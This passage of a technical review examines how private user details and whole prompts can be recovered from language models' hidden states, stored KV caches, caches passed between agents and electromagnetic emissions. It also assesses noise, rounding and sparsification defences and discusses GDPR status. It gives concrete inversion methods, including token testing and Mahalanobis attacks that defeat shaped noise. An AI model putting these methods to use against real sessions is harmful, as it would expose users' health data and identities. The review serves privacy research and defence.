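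Two more tests used 60 held-out authors and a different hybrid model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny. This model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and which ones it uses depends partly on the earlier conversation. The observer measured which sub-networks were used, either directly in software or indirectly from the graphics card's power use, and compared the results for each author with those for known public conversations. In one test, only the recurrent state came from the author's comments, while the other used everything the model had stored for the session.

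| Test | Authors | Mean error, software | Mean error, power | Mean error, median guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recurrent state | 300 | 6.6 years | not tested | 11.3 years |
| Sub-network choices, recurrent state only | 60 | 7.6 years | 7.8 years | 11.3 years |
| Sub-network choices, whole session | 60 | 8.3 years | 9.6 years | 11.3 years |

With an error of 6.6 years, an eavesdropper might take Maria Lopez for 40 or 54. That is accurate enough to choose advertisements for her or tell her apart from a student, but not to reveal her date of birth or get anyone past a security check. In the best test, 48% of guesses were within five years of the true age, twice the share achieved by always guessing the median age. The eavesdropper has no obvious way of knowing whether a particular guess is one of them.

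An error of 9.6 years is less than two years smaller than the error from assigning everyone the same age. An estimate this rough takes very little privacy from a single victim, although someone profiling thousands of people could get slightly better statistics from such estimates.

How well a probe can read a writer's age depends largely on how strongly the writing hints at it. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that read four user attributes from Llama-2-Chat. The probes looked very accurate, but *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) found that a simple classifier could do about as well by counting words and short strings of letters in the conversations.

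| Attribute | Probe on hidden states | Wording alone | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 98% | 98% | 25% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 50% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 33% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 33% |

Dashboard got these scores by adding an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", after the user's message and reading the state at the sentence's last token. A server that holds the model could do the same with a private copy of the session. Someone with only stored states couldn't add the sentence, but probes that read the state at the end of the user's message were still 91% to 96% accurate.

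The probes' accuracy rose with depth, which the Dashboard paper took as a sign that they weren't simply picking up the raw text. Garg's result weakens that argument. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the last token of the added sentence starts with no information about the conversation, and attention needs several layers to move that information into it.

Garg's objection is to the claim that the model builds up a picture of its user. It matters less for privacy, because an eavesdropper doesn't have the text and can still use a probe to learn private attributes from the states. But it does affect how well the scores predict results for real users. A probe can't do better than the best possible reader of the text, and the clues in this collection were obvious. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had written the conversations by playing users with the given attributes.

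The word-counting classifier also learned the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to 88% for age and 76% for gender. The writers in SynthPAI are also synthetic, so age errors could be larger for real people than Fu and colleagues found.

Results on conversations with real people are much weaker. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on the states of Gemma and Llama models, and the probes generally beat simple baselines only in some later layers. The study also had Kimi, a large model, predict users' attributes from the full text of their conversations. On a scale of 0 to 100, Kimi scored 50.5 for age, while always choosing the most common age group would have scored 52.8. Kimi beat the same kind of baseline for gender (58.6 against 49.8), but not for education or marital status.

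If a capable model can't infer a user's age from the full conversation, a probe on its hidden states is unlikely to do much better. Ordinary requests for recipes or help with a spreadsheet may reveal very little about the person who wrote them, so a careful eavesdropper would want a probe that can return no answer. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) added a "no information" category when training its probes, but used only introductions in which people explicitly stated their attributes.

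### Names and long identifiers

A name is easy to recover from the hidden state at its own position but much harder to recover from an average of the states across a message. *It's How You Ask* (2026) averaged the states over all the tokens of a message and trained probes to tell whether the name at the end was typical of women or men. Accuracy peaked at 71.7% at layer 5 and was between 61% and 68% at most other layers, compared with about 50% by chance. Identifying the gender of a name is also far easier than identifying the name itself.

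From the same averages, probes distinguished wording associated with women from wording associated with men 98.8% of the time at layer 5. Style affects words throughout a message, while a name takes up only a token or two and contributes little to the average. At layer 0, before any attention, even the style probes did no better than chance, which is puzzling because an average of token embeddings should already reflect which words the message contains.

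Recovery of names from sentence embeddings, which also compress a text into one vector, depends on the kind of text. In *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, the main attack recovered about 40% of named entities from casual conversations but only about 15% from question-answering texts. When Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities, they recovered countries and nationalities well but usually not individual dates and years. Both attacks rely on trained decoders, which can guess a common nationality more easily than an arbitrary date.

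Long random strings are hard to recover even when the eavesdropper has a state for every token. The decoder that Dai and colleagues trained on states from shared fine-tuning recovered fewer than 10% of Bitcoin addresses and UUIDs (randomly generated identifiers) with Bloom-7B1 and Llama 3 8B, and about 20% with GPT2-XL. One wrong token makes the whole string wrong, so the exact attacks, which check every token, should do better.

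### Prompts with several ages or names

Qu and colleagues object that a long prompt may contain several values for one attribute. The experiments with PINs and private conditions didn't test this case, because each prompt contained only one value of the kind the probe was meant to recover.

Suppose Maria Lopez writes that she is 47 and her daughter is 19, and the eavesdropper has only the last state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so if the state held an equal mixture of the two ages, the probe could return their average, 33. Digit probes could combine the 4 from 47 with the 9 from 19 and return 49. Training on prompts with several ages might help, but the eavesdropper would have to decide whose age the probe should predict.

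If the eavesdropper has a hidden state for every token, it can run the probe at each position and find both 47 and 19. To work out whose ages these are, it also has to recover the nearby words. That means reconstructing part of the prompt, which ordinary inversion attacks could also do.

Inferring age from writing style has a similar problem. A message usually has only one sender, but people paste in letters, essays and e-mails by others, and a probe that reads the whole session may estimate the age of the wrong writer. If Maria Lopez pasted in her daughter's university application and asked for help with it, the probe could estimate the user's age as 19.

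## Stored caches and physical signals as sources of hidden states

In split inference, the system sends hidden states to the server. Other eavesdroppers might find them in storage, where services keep intermediate results to avoid repeating computation, or estimate them from the signals a computer gives off.

### What a KV cache holds

A token's keys and values, which attention uses to bring in information from earlier positions, don't change as the text grows, so a model stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. This store is the KV cache. In a Llama model, each layer computes them from the state h that it receives at position t:

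k = R(t) W_k n(h)

v = W_v n(h)

Here n is normalisation, W_k and W_v are fixed weight matrices, and R(t) is a rotation that encodes the position. In the first layer, h is the token's embedding, so the value for "47" is the same in every prompt and the key differs only by the rotation. In later layers, the key and value also depend on the tokens before "47".

In Llama-3.1-8B, a state of 4,096 numbers gives a key of 1,024 numbers and a value of 1,024. Over 32 layers, this makes 65,536 numbers per token, so the cache for the 20-token prompt about Maria Lopez takes 2.5 MiB at 16 bits per number. A key and value together have half as many numbers as the state, but an eavesdropper only has to tell apart the vectors that real tokens produce.

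Commercial services keep caches to reuse work when several requests begin with the same text. According to OpenAI's documentation, its prompt cache stores keys and values, not tokens. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, typically clears caches after 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity. An extended option keeps them for up to 24 hours and can move them from a graphics card's memory to storage on the same machine.

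### What attacks on caches recovered

Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, tested three attacks on 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations. (They are a different group from the Luo and colleagues who trained decoders on hidden states.) They assume the eavesdropper is the company running the service, which has the cache and the weights of at least the underlying public model. They say that operators almost always move and store caches unencrypted because encryption would slow the service down. Even some systems that run the model inside a trusted execution environment keep the cache outside it, since caches can be very large.

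The first attack solves the equations above for h. It achieves a ROUGE-L of 100% on the first layer of Llama-7B, an older model whose matrices W_k and W_v are square. In deeper layers it returns another hidden state instead of an embedding, and ROUGE-L falls below 7%. Most newer models have smaller keys and values, and the attack failed on nearly all of them except Llama-3.2-1B, where ROUGE-L was 99.4%. The paper attributes this success to the size of the model's keys relative to its hidden states, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the attack recovered nothing from the 3-billion-parameter version, which has relatively larger keys.

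The second attack tests one token at a time, like the exact attacks on hidden states, but compares keys and values. It tries likely tokens first, in batches of 256, and accepts a candidate whose distance from the observed entry is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. This rule wrongly accepts about 0.13% of incorrect tokens, so if the right token is the 64th one tried, the attack reaches it without an error only 92% of the time. At that rate, it would recover a 50-token prompt perfectly about 1% of the time. The recovered prompts had ROUGE-L scores between 36% and 84% when the eavesdropper had the right weights.

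Setting the threshold from caches of known text nearly eliminated the errors. The table shows ROUGE-L for this version and for the third attack, which attaches the stolen cache to a model and prompts the model to repeat the cached text.

| Model that produced the cache | Eavesdropper's weights | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Asking for a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | same | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% |
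| Llama-3.1-8B | same | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | same | 100% | 97.7% | 99.6% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.8% | 12.2% | 47.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-7B | 5.2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The token-testing attack needs the cache of only one layer, while asking the model to repeat its input needs the cache of every layer. The paper calls token testing highly effective against the fine-tuned model, which is true of the first layer but not of the middle one. An eavesdropper with the whole cache would use the first layer. The paper attributes the failure on Llama-2-7B to mismatched architectures. The two models have nearly the same architecture, but Meta trained them separately, so the difference in weights is the more likely reason.

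At a ROUGE-L of 42%, the recovered text could be a fair account of Maria Lopez's symptoms with the wrong age.

An ordinary customer can sometimes learn about another customer's text from a shared cache without seeing the cache's contents. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that an attacker can submit a guess at the text, and a faster reply suggests that the service had already processed it. Luo, Shao and colleagues consider this impractical because current systems store tokens in blocks of 16 and reuse a block only if all of it matches, which leaves about 10^80 possibilities. That figure assumes blind guessing, and an attacker who knew the wording of a standard form and wanted only the age entered on it would have about a hundred versions to try. Keeping customers' caches separate prevents this attack between customers, and Microsoft says it doesn't share caches between Azure subscriptions.

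### Caches passed between AI agents

Some systems divide a task among several AI agents, each a language model with its own role. The agents usually exchange text, but *KVMARK* (2026) explains that agents running the same model can pass each other their caches directly, because the dimensions match. The receiving agent doesn't need to reprocess the text. It also receives everything in the sender's context, including details the sender would have left out of a written message.

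Agents that run different models need a mapper to convert one model's cache into the other's format, but this conversion doesn't hide the text. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) matched first-layer entries of converted caches to a table computed from the public receiving model. With one mapper, they recovered 94.6% of tokens and all ten private fields, such as names and diagnoses, in each of 500 synthetic records.

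Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *LCGuard*, tried to remove private details from caches before agents send them. A small network adds a learned correction to each key and value. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct the sender's private input from the corrected cache, while the correcting network learns to minimise

task loss − β × reconstruction loss.

The first term rewards caches that help the next agent do its task, the second rewards caches that the decoder can't read, and β sets the balance between them. The two networks train in turns, so the correction has to work against a decoder that adapts to it.

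The group measured the results on two privacy benchmarks, PrivacyLens and AgentLeak. The table covers chains of three or four agents. "Recovered" is the share of private inputs that the decoder reconstructed.

| Model | Benchmark | Recovered, before → after | Task accuracy, before → after | Helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | PrivacyLens | 87.1% → 21.6% | 72.0% → 71.0% | 78.0% → 71.0% |
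| Qwen3-4B | AgentLeak | 88.0% → 25.9% | 64.0% → 62.9% | 76.0% → 70.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | PrivacyLens | 88.5% → 20.5% | 74.0% → 72.5% | 80.5% → 73.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | AgentLeak | 89.5% → 23.5% | 66.0% → 65.0% | 78.5% → 72.0% |

Task accuracy fell by only one or two points, and helpfulness by six or seven. Most of the speed advantage remained, since passing corrected caches took 28% as long as exchanging text, compared with 24% for raw caches.

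We treat the recovery figures with some caution. A language model judged whether each reconstruction meant the same as the original, so the figures don't measure how often the decoder got an account number exactly right. The recovery rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, omitted here, are identical on both benchmarks for every method, which is very unlikely if the group measured them separately.

The larger problem is the choice of attacker. In another test, recovery from protected caches rose from 28.5% with a simple decoder to 36.5% with a four-layer transformer, and a stronger decoder might do better. None of these decoders tests tokens one at a time. An eavesdropper who had the weights and the correcting network could apply the same correction to each candidate token's cache and look for a match. This would fail only if the correction made different tokens almost indistinguishable, and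 the experiments don't show that it does. According to the paper, the correction applies to the last layer's keys and values, so if a system passed on the other layers unchanged, an eavesdropper could use those instead.

### Hidden states estimated from electromagnetic signals

Running a model on one's own device avoids sending hidden states to anyone, but the processor still gives off a weak electromagnetic field that varies with the numbers it processes. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, an October 2026 study, recorded this field near a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, while it ran Llama-3.2-1B.

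The researchers focused on the step in which the model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix to score every possible next token. They collected 120,750 recordings as the model produced 50 known words, mostly about health, and trained a network to estimate the state's 2,048 numbers from a recording. Multiplying the estimated state by the model's public matrix gave the right word from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens 94.3% of the time.

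For words outside the training set, the correct token was among the top 100 guesses in 67% of recordings but essentially never in the top five. Such guesses can suggest that someone is discussing medicine, but they are not accurate enough to read the reply.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the prompt from the same estimated state. A small network expands the state's 2,048 numbers into 48 vectors, which T5 takes in place of word embeddings and turns into text. The researchers trained this decoder without recordings, by running about 2.6 million prompts through the public model and saving the exact states. On 1,024 test prompts, the reconstructions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.82 with the originals, and 88.7% contained the right keyword.

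Every test prompt behind these scores asked the model to say "hello" followed by one keyword and nothing else. If the keywords came from the list of 50, as they apparently did, there were only 50 different prompts, and identifying one takes less than six bits. A reconstruction can name the wrong keyword and still closely resemble the original. For example, the decoder turned the prompt for "sadness" into an instruction to write "hello sleep" once. The study doesn't report the similarity score for guessing the same "hello" instruction every time. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell from the 0.82 score how much of the prompt came from the signal.

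The researchers excluded the exact wording of the test prompts from the decoder's training data, so it had to express the instruction in other words. But the data included 136,000 prompts generated by filling slots in other templates, which may have taught it to produce instructions of this kind.

The keyword result has a different weakness, because the keyword was also the word the model was about to output. The model uses the final state to predict that word, so reading the keyword from it is closer to recovering the reply than the prompt. The test does not show that an eavesdropper could learn Maria Lopez's age from the state used to predict "see" in "see a doctor".

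The study gives good evidence that a physical signal can reveal words the model produces if the attacker has trained on those words, but weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The conditions also favoured the attacker, because the researchers fixed the processor's speed and had the device mark the start of the relevant step in the recordings. They suggest ways to do without both, but did not test them.

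Some attacks recover tokens from other signals without estimating a hidden state. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes one in which a program on the same machine infers tokens from how the processor's memory cache behaves when the model looks up embeddings.

### What each source gives an eavesdropper

| Source | What it reveals | Exact or noisy | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | one state per token, at one layer | exact unless the system adds noise | a place in the chain of machines |
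| Stored KV cache | keys and values for every token, usually at every layer | exact unless compressed | the memory or storage that holds it |
| Cache passed between agents | the same | exact, or altered by a mapper or a correction | an agent, a log or the connection between agents |
| Timing of a shared cache | whether someone has already submitted a guessed text | noisy | a customer account |
| Electromagnetic field | one last-layer state per generated token | noisy | closeness to the device, and a similar device for training |

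A stolen cache is the most useful source to an eavesdropper because it includes the first layer, where each token's entry depends almost entirely on that token. The electromagnetic attack is the least useful because it yields one inexact state for each word of the reply, while the exact attacks need a state for every token of the prompt.

All the recoveries described here come from experiments on public or synthetic data, and none involved a theft from a working service. That is only weak evidence that no such thefts have happened, because copying a cache is hard to notice, and a company that doesn't think of caches as user data might not investigate or report losing one.

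### Are stored states personal data?

In 2024, the Hamburg data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the text into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument concerns training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt. They say that a company storing or transmitting those states is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same legal duties as if it kept the text. This is compatible with the Hamburg paper, in which the commissioner accepts that people can ask to access an AI system's input and output or have them erased.

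The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that others are reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking account of cost, time and available technology. This is a practical test, so the recovery experiments are more relevant to it than the injectivity theorem.

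The argument is strong for a full cache held by the company that runs the model. The company has the weights, so it could recover the text by token testing, and it often has an account that links the prompt to a person. If it deleted Maria Lopez's message but kept the cache, it would still have her name, her age and the fact that she reported chest pain, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection.

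Treating caches the same as the text they came from doesn't make every cache personal data. For example, a question about the boiling point of water identifies nobody if no account is attached, and neither does its cache.

It is less clear whether hidden states are personal data for someone who holds only one state, or who has neither the weights nor a way to query the model. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every holder. By that reasoning, the same states could be personal data for the company that computed them but not for an auditor with no realistic way to decode them. They could become personal data for the auditor too if the model's weights became public or attacks improved.

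In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter view of weights than Hamburg had. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. This opinion also concerns trained models rather than stored states, but a full cache would plainly fail the same test.

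Company promises about retention don't always follow these lines. OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model providers, discusses whether automatic caching breaks a promise of "zero data retention" in *Is implicit caching prompt retention*. It says that caching a customer has explicitly requested never counts as retention. Under the GDPR, storage counts as processing whether or not the customer asked for it, even if it lasts only a few minutes, though OpenRouter's position may be a reasonable reading of a contract.

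## Defences that add noise or reshape the states

A device or company that has to pass on hidden states can alter them first, by adding random noise, rounding the numbers or setting some of them to zero. The change has to be large enough to make different tokens' states look alike, but small enough for the remaining layers to predict the next token well. In most published tests, the predictions fail before the change is large enough to hide the prompt.

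### How much noise hides a token

In the toy model, an eavesdropper who picks the nearest candidate gets "hurts" wrong only if noise lowers the third state by more than 1.33. With Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, this happens 0.4% of the time at a standard deviation of 0.5, 9% at 1 and 39% at 5. If two candidates' states are a distance m apart and the noise has standard deviation σ in every entry, the chance of confusing the true candidate with the other is

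Φ(−m / 2σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Noise with standard deviation σ on each of 4,096 entries moves a state by about 64σ in total. Only movement towards a wrong candidate can cause a mistake, though, and that part has a standard deviation of σ. If every wrong token's state were at least 10σ from the true one, an eavesdropper choosing among 128,000 tokens would be wrong less than 4% of the time. SipIt's guarantee would no longer apply, because it requires the total error to be less than half the margin.

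Predictions can be much more fragile. Bell added noise to the middle layer of Mistral-7B and measured the damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the clean and noisy models give to the next token t. At σ = 1, the average KL was 7.12 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the clean model had been certain of the next token, a KL of 7.12 would mean that the noisy model gave it a probability of 0.08%. Yet an attacker who compared the noisy state with those of 500 candidate prompts still picked the right prompt 93.6% of the time. At σ = 2, the attacker's success fell to 19.2%, but by then the model had long been useless.

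### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee about how much a noisy output can reveal. For hidden states, it can cover any two prompts that differ in one token. The system is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(output in S | prompt 1) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | prompt 2) + δ.

Suppose an eavesdropper thinks Maria Lopez is equally likely to be 47 or 48. Leaving aside the small allowance δ, at ε = 1 the noisy states can shift those odds to at most 2.7 to 1. At ε = 8 the limit is almost 3,000 to 1, which is hardly any protection. The guarantee also weakens as prompts differ more, with kε replacing ε for two prompts that differ in k tokens.

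The two standard methods set the noise according to the largest distance between the states of any two such prompts:

- The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|/b) to each entry, where b = Δ₁/ε and Δ₁ is the largest L1 distance. It needs no δ.
- The Gaussian mechanism uses σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, for ε up to 1, where Δ₂ is the largest ordinary distance.

Neighbouring states in the middle layer of Mistral-7B are typically about 5 apart. Even if 5 were the maximum distance, the Gaussian formula with ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001 would give σ = 26.5, and σ = 1 is already enough to ruin the predictions. Tighter formulas reduce the required σ somewhat. Laplace noise would be worse, because a distance of 5 spread evenly over 4,096 entries is an L1 distance of 320, so b would have to be 320.

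These figures are for one state. Changing the tenth of 20 tokens alters the states at that token and the ten after it, and an eavesdropper who sees all eleven can combine the evidence. If each state moved by 5, the joint distance would be 5√11 ≈ 16.6, and the noise would have to be more than three times as large to give the same protection.

Bell estimated ε for five models, using 500 pairs of prompts for each. These estimates are not guarantees, because a guarantee has to cover every pair. With enough noise to bring the estimate down to 16 or less, the attacker found the right prompt at most 8.2% of the time, but the noise also raised the average KL divergence to roughly 8 to 15 nats.

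Training a model with differential privacy doesn't help, because it protects the training data and not the prompts that people submit later. Bell fine-tuned GPT-2 this way at ε = 2, 4 and 8, and the attacker still identified every new prompt from its hidden state.

### Tests with noise and rounding

In their four-party test on Llama-65B, Qu and colleagues also had each participant alter its states before sending them on. They measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity under Llama-7B, where lower is better.

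| Change to the states | Tokens recovered | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

Rounding to 8 bits gave about the same protection as the noise and did less damage to the text. At 4 bits, recovery of named entities fell from 66% to 0.6%. The attack still recovered 28.9% of tokens, but some of these may have been good guesses, because its shortlist includes a language model's suggestions. Rounding to 4 bits also did a lot of damage to the text, which had a perplexity of 28.3. A better rounding method would probably do less damage, but it would also preserve more of the differences between tokens.

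Dong and colleagues tested quantisation, dropout, noisy embeddings and Laplace noise, and concluded that none of the four fully prevented inversion.

Fan and colleagues added noise to the states leaving the device's fifth layer and ran their own attack, ActInv. GPT-4o graded the models' answers from 0 to 4. The paper doesn't give grades for models without added noise, but noise of 0.0001 should be close to none. The table shows results for general questions.

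| Model | Noise level | Token precision of the attack | Answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0001 | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.0001 | 96.4% | 2.47 |
| Falcon3-1B | 0.1 | 95.6% | 1.98 |
| Falcon3-1B | 1 | 78.7% | 0.53 |

At the highest level, Falcon3-1B's answers were nearly worthless, yet the attacker could still read most of the prompt. For Qwen3-0.6B, answer quality and prompt recovery both collapsed between 0.1 and 1. Fan and colleagues tested nothing in between, so their results don't show whether an intermediate level would hide much of the prompt while keeping the answers usable.

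### Why noise levels don't carry over between models

The effect of a given amount of noise depends on how large the states are and how far apart they lie. Noise of 1 left 79.5% of tokens readable in Llama-65B and almost none in Qwen3-0.6B, but this alone doesn't show that Llama-65B is easier to attack. In Bell's measurements, the typical distance between neighbouring states was 47.4 in the middle layer of GPT-2 Small, 11.1 in its last layer and 5.13 in the middle layer of Mistral-7B, so noise of 1 is 2%, 9% and 19% of those distances.

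Bell estimates that the same small amount of noise damages predictions about 37 times as much at layer 4 of Mistral-7B as at layer 31.

Shrinking a model's states does little to hide the prompt, because an attacker can scale them back up. Bell retrained GPT-2 Small with penalties meant to make prompts harder to tell apart. One penalty cut the distance between neighbouring states from 147 to 65, but mostly by scaling all the states down.

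The papers also label noise differently. Fan and colleagues call their levels variances in one place and intensities in another, so 0.1 could mean a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.32. A fairer comparison would ignore the noise level and plot the attacker's success against the loss in prediction quality for each model.

### Setting part of each state to zero

Sparsification keeps the largest entries of a state and sets the rest to zero. Dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero. Fan and colleagues propose PriPert, a version of sparsification that uses gradients of the device's layers to choose which entries to keep, aiming to make the attacker's reconstruction as wrong as possible. The table compares PriPert with ordinary sparsification on Qwen3-0.6B.

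| Share set to zero | Sparsification: attack precision | Sparsification: answer grade | PriPert: attack precision | PriPert: answer grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.7% | 3.13 | 88.6% | 3.22 |
| 50% | 92.9% | 2.36 | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| 70% | 69.6% | 1.84 | 18.0% | 2.63 |
| 90% | 27.8% | 1.62 | 3.5% | 2.34 |

PriPert looks much better on both counts. It did worse on Falcon3-1B, where zeroing half the entries still left the attack with 58.5% precision and halved the answer grade. It also takes 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with 1.0 second for ordinary sparsification, and would be slower on a phone.

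The more serious problem is that the attacker in these tests didn't make proper use of the zeros. Fan and colleagues are wrong to argue that ActInv already adapts to them because cosine distance is insensitive to zero entries. The formula also includes the length of the candidate's full state. Suppose the true state is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). The true state's cosine similarity with the sent state is only 0.6, while a wrong candidate, (2, 0.5), scores 0.97. An attacker who compared only the non-zero entry would see that the true candidate matches exactly and the wrong one doesn't.

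PriPert doesn't alter the entries it keeps, and the server in this setting knows the weights, so the server could test tokens one at a time and compare only those entries. Each state in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers, so removing 90% of them leaves about 100 exact values, which should be far more than needed to identify a token. The paper includes a theorem that sets a minimum reconstruction error for any attack, but the proof assumes that the attacker tries to match the altered state, including its zeros. Nobody appears to have tested PriPert against an attack that ignores the zeros, but there is little reason to expect such an attack to fail.

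In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked why some people enjoy being scared, for instance by horror movies or roller coasters. With 90% of the entries set to zero, ActInv returned gibberish, but the server's model still answered the question and mentioned both horror movies and roller coasters. The information had therefore reached the server, even though ActInv failed to extract it.

### Noise aimed at the prompt

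Bell looked for noise that would disturb the attacker more than the model. This is possible if predictions depend on some directions in the state and prompts differ along others. For example, if a state has two entries, where the first determines the next token and the second differs between prompts, all the noise should go into the second entry.

For a small change a to the state, the average KL is approximately

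½ aᵀFa,

where the matrix F, called the Fisher information, records how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 128 directions seemed to account for over 99% of this sensitivity. That would leave thousands of directions for noise. The differences between prompts were spread widely, and the 128 directions contained roughly what any 128 random directions would.

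Bell calculated the 99% figure from only 200 prompts per model. A second set of 200 prompts also had 128 dominant directions, but they were mostly different, and the first set's directions captured only 5% to 7% of the sensitivity in the second. A defender relying on the first set's directions would often add noise where the model is sensitive.

Bell then chose the 128 directions in which prompts differed most relative to the directions' effect on predictions, and added noise only in those directions. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who compared ordinary distances found the right prompt 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for other noise shapes that damaged predictions equally. Even before it was broken, the defence had little practical use because the average KL divergence was 7.05 nats.

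An attacker who knows the shape of the noise can do better than compare ordinary distances. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise, h̃ the noisy state and c a candidate's state, the attacker ranks candidates by

(h̃ − c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h̃ − c).

The attacker uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to directions with more noise. If some directions have no noise, the attacker adds a small constant to the noise covariance matrix Σ so that it has an inverse. In Mistral-7B, the noise left 3,968 of the states' 4,096 dimensions unchanged. The attacker relied on those and found the right prompt every time, at every noise level.

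An attacker will probably know the defence, since the software that adds the noise has to run on users' devices or on machines in the network. Keeping the method secret would protect users only until someone examined the program. The random values can stay secret, but they have to be new each time. Even then, if a device sends the same prompt 100 times with independent noise, averaging the states makes the noise ten times smaller.

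Testing a defence against one strong attacker isn't enough either. Bell trained decoders to reconstruct GPT-2 prompts from a single noisy state. The noise confined to 128 directions protected best against these decoders, although the Mahalanobis attacker had defeated it completely on Mistral-7B. The decoders reached at most 8% token accuracy even on clean states, so their failure is little evidence that a better decoder would also fail.

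### The empty middle

Bell next tested 1,536 combinations of noise shape, noise level, model and layer, covering 32 layers across five models. The attackers saw only the state at the last position and chose among 50,000 candidate prompts. A combination counted as moderately useful if the noisy model's top prediction matched the clean model's at least half the time, and as moderately private if the most successful attacker was right at most half the time.

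No combination met both conditions, even with the required agreement lowered to 20%. At 10%, three combinations qualified, all in the first two layers of GPT-2 Small. Bell calls this gap between useful and private settings the empty middle.

The most private way of distributing the noise gave each entry an amount inversely proportional to its effect on predictions, so every entry contributed equally to the damage. At the highest noise level, no attacker did better than 0.1% in any of the 32 layers, but the average KL divergence was between 8.7 and 15.8 nats, so the model no longer made sensible predictions.

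The sensitivity-based noise also worked against a decoder that saw the state at every position of 32-token GPT-2 prompts. The decoder recovered 94% of prompts exactly from clean states, 22.6% with equal noise on every entry, and none with the sensitivity-based noise. Bell ran both kinds of noise at a nominal level of 5, but the comparison is not fair because the sensitivity-based noise changed predictions more at that level in other tests on GPT-2 Small. Its average KL was 9.5 to 13.6 nats, compared with 4.8 for equal noise. Even so, equal noise severely damaged the predictions and still let the decoder recover 95.3% of the tokens.

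A theorem in the paper gives one reason Gaussian noise works poorly as a defence. When the d directions of a state are rescaled so that predictions are equally sensitive to all of them, keeping the average KL below K nats limits the sum of the noise variances to 2K. At least one direction therefore has a variance of no more than 2K/d. With K = 1 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation in that direction is at most 0.022. Two states that differ by 1 in that direction are at least 45 standard deviations apart, although swapping them would change the prediction by only about half a nat.

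The theorem shows that no Gaussian noise can hide every possible difference between prompts with only a small loss of utility. As Bell acknowledges, real prompts may not differ in the direction that the noise leaves exposed, so the theorem doesn't by itself explain why all 1,536 combinations failed.

### A model built to tolerate noise

Bell instead trains a model that predicts mainly from a small part of its state. The split-memory transformer divides each state, which has 768 numbers in the main experiment, into a narrow trunk of 64 or 128 numbers and a wide memory that holds the rest. The memory can read freely from the trunk at every layer, but the trunk reads from the memory only through a learned multiplier that starts at 0.01. The model predicts the next token from the trunk alone, so noise in the memory should do little harm to its predictions.

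Bell scores each model by how much the best-shaped noise would weaken an attacker who knows the shape, compared with noise that is equal in every direction and does the same estimated damage. A score of 1 means that shaping the noise gives no advantage.

| Model, about 90 million parameters | Score | Prediction loss, in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.1–1.3 | 4.23 | 69 |
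| Split memory, trunk of 128 | 7.3–11.7 | 5.80 | 330 |
| Split memory, trunk of 64 | 20.7–32.7 | 6.08 | 437 |

Even without noise, the model with the narrower trunk had more than six times the perplexity of the ordinary one. The gap grew with model size, from 1.18 nats at 30 million parameters to 2.15 at about a billion. However, all these models were trained on only 164 million tokens, and Bell puts the right amount for a billion parameters at around 20 billion, so the gap could be quite different for a fully trained model.

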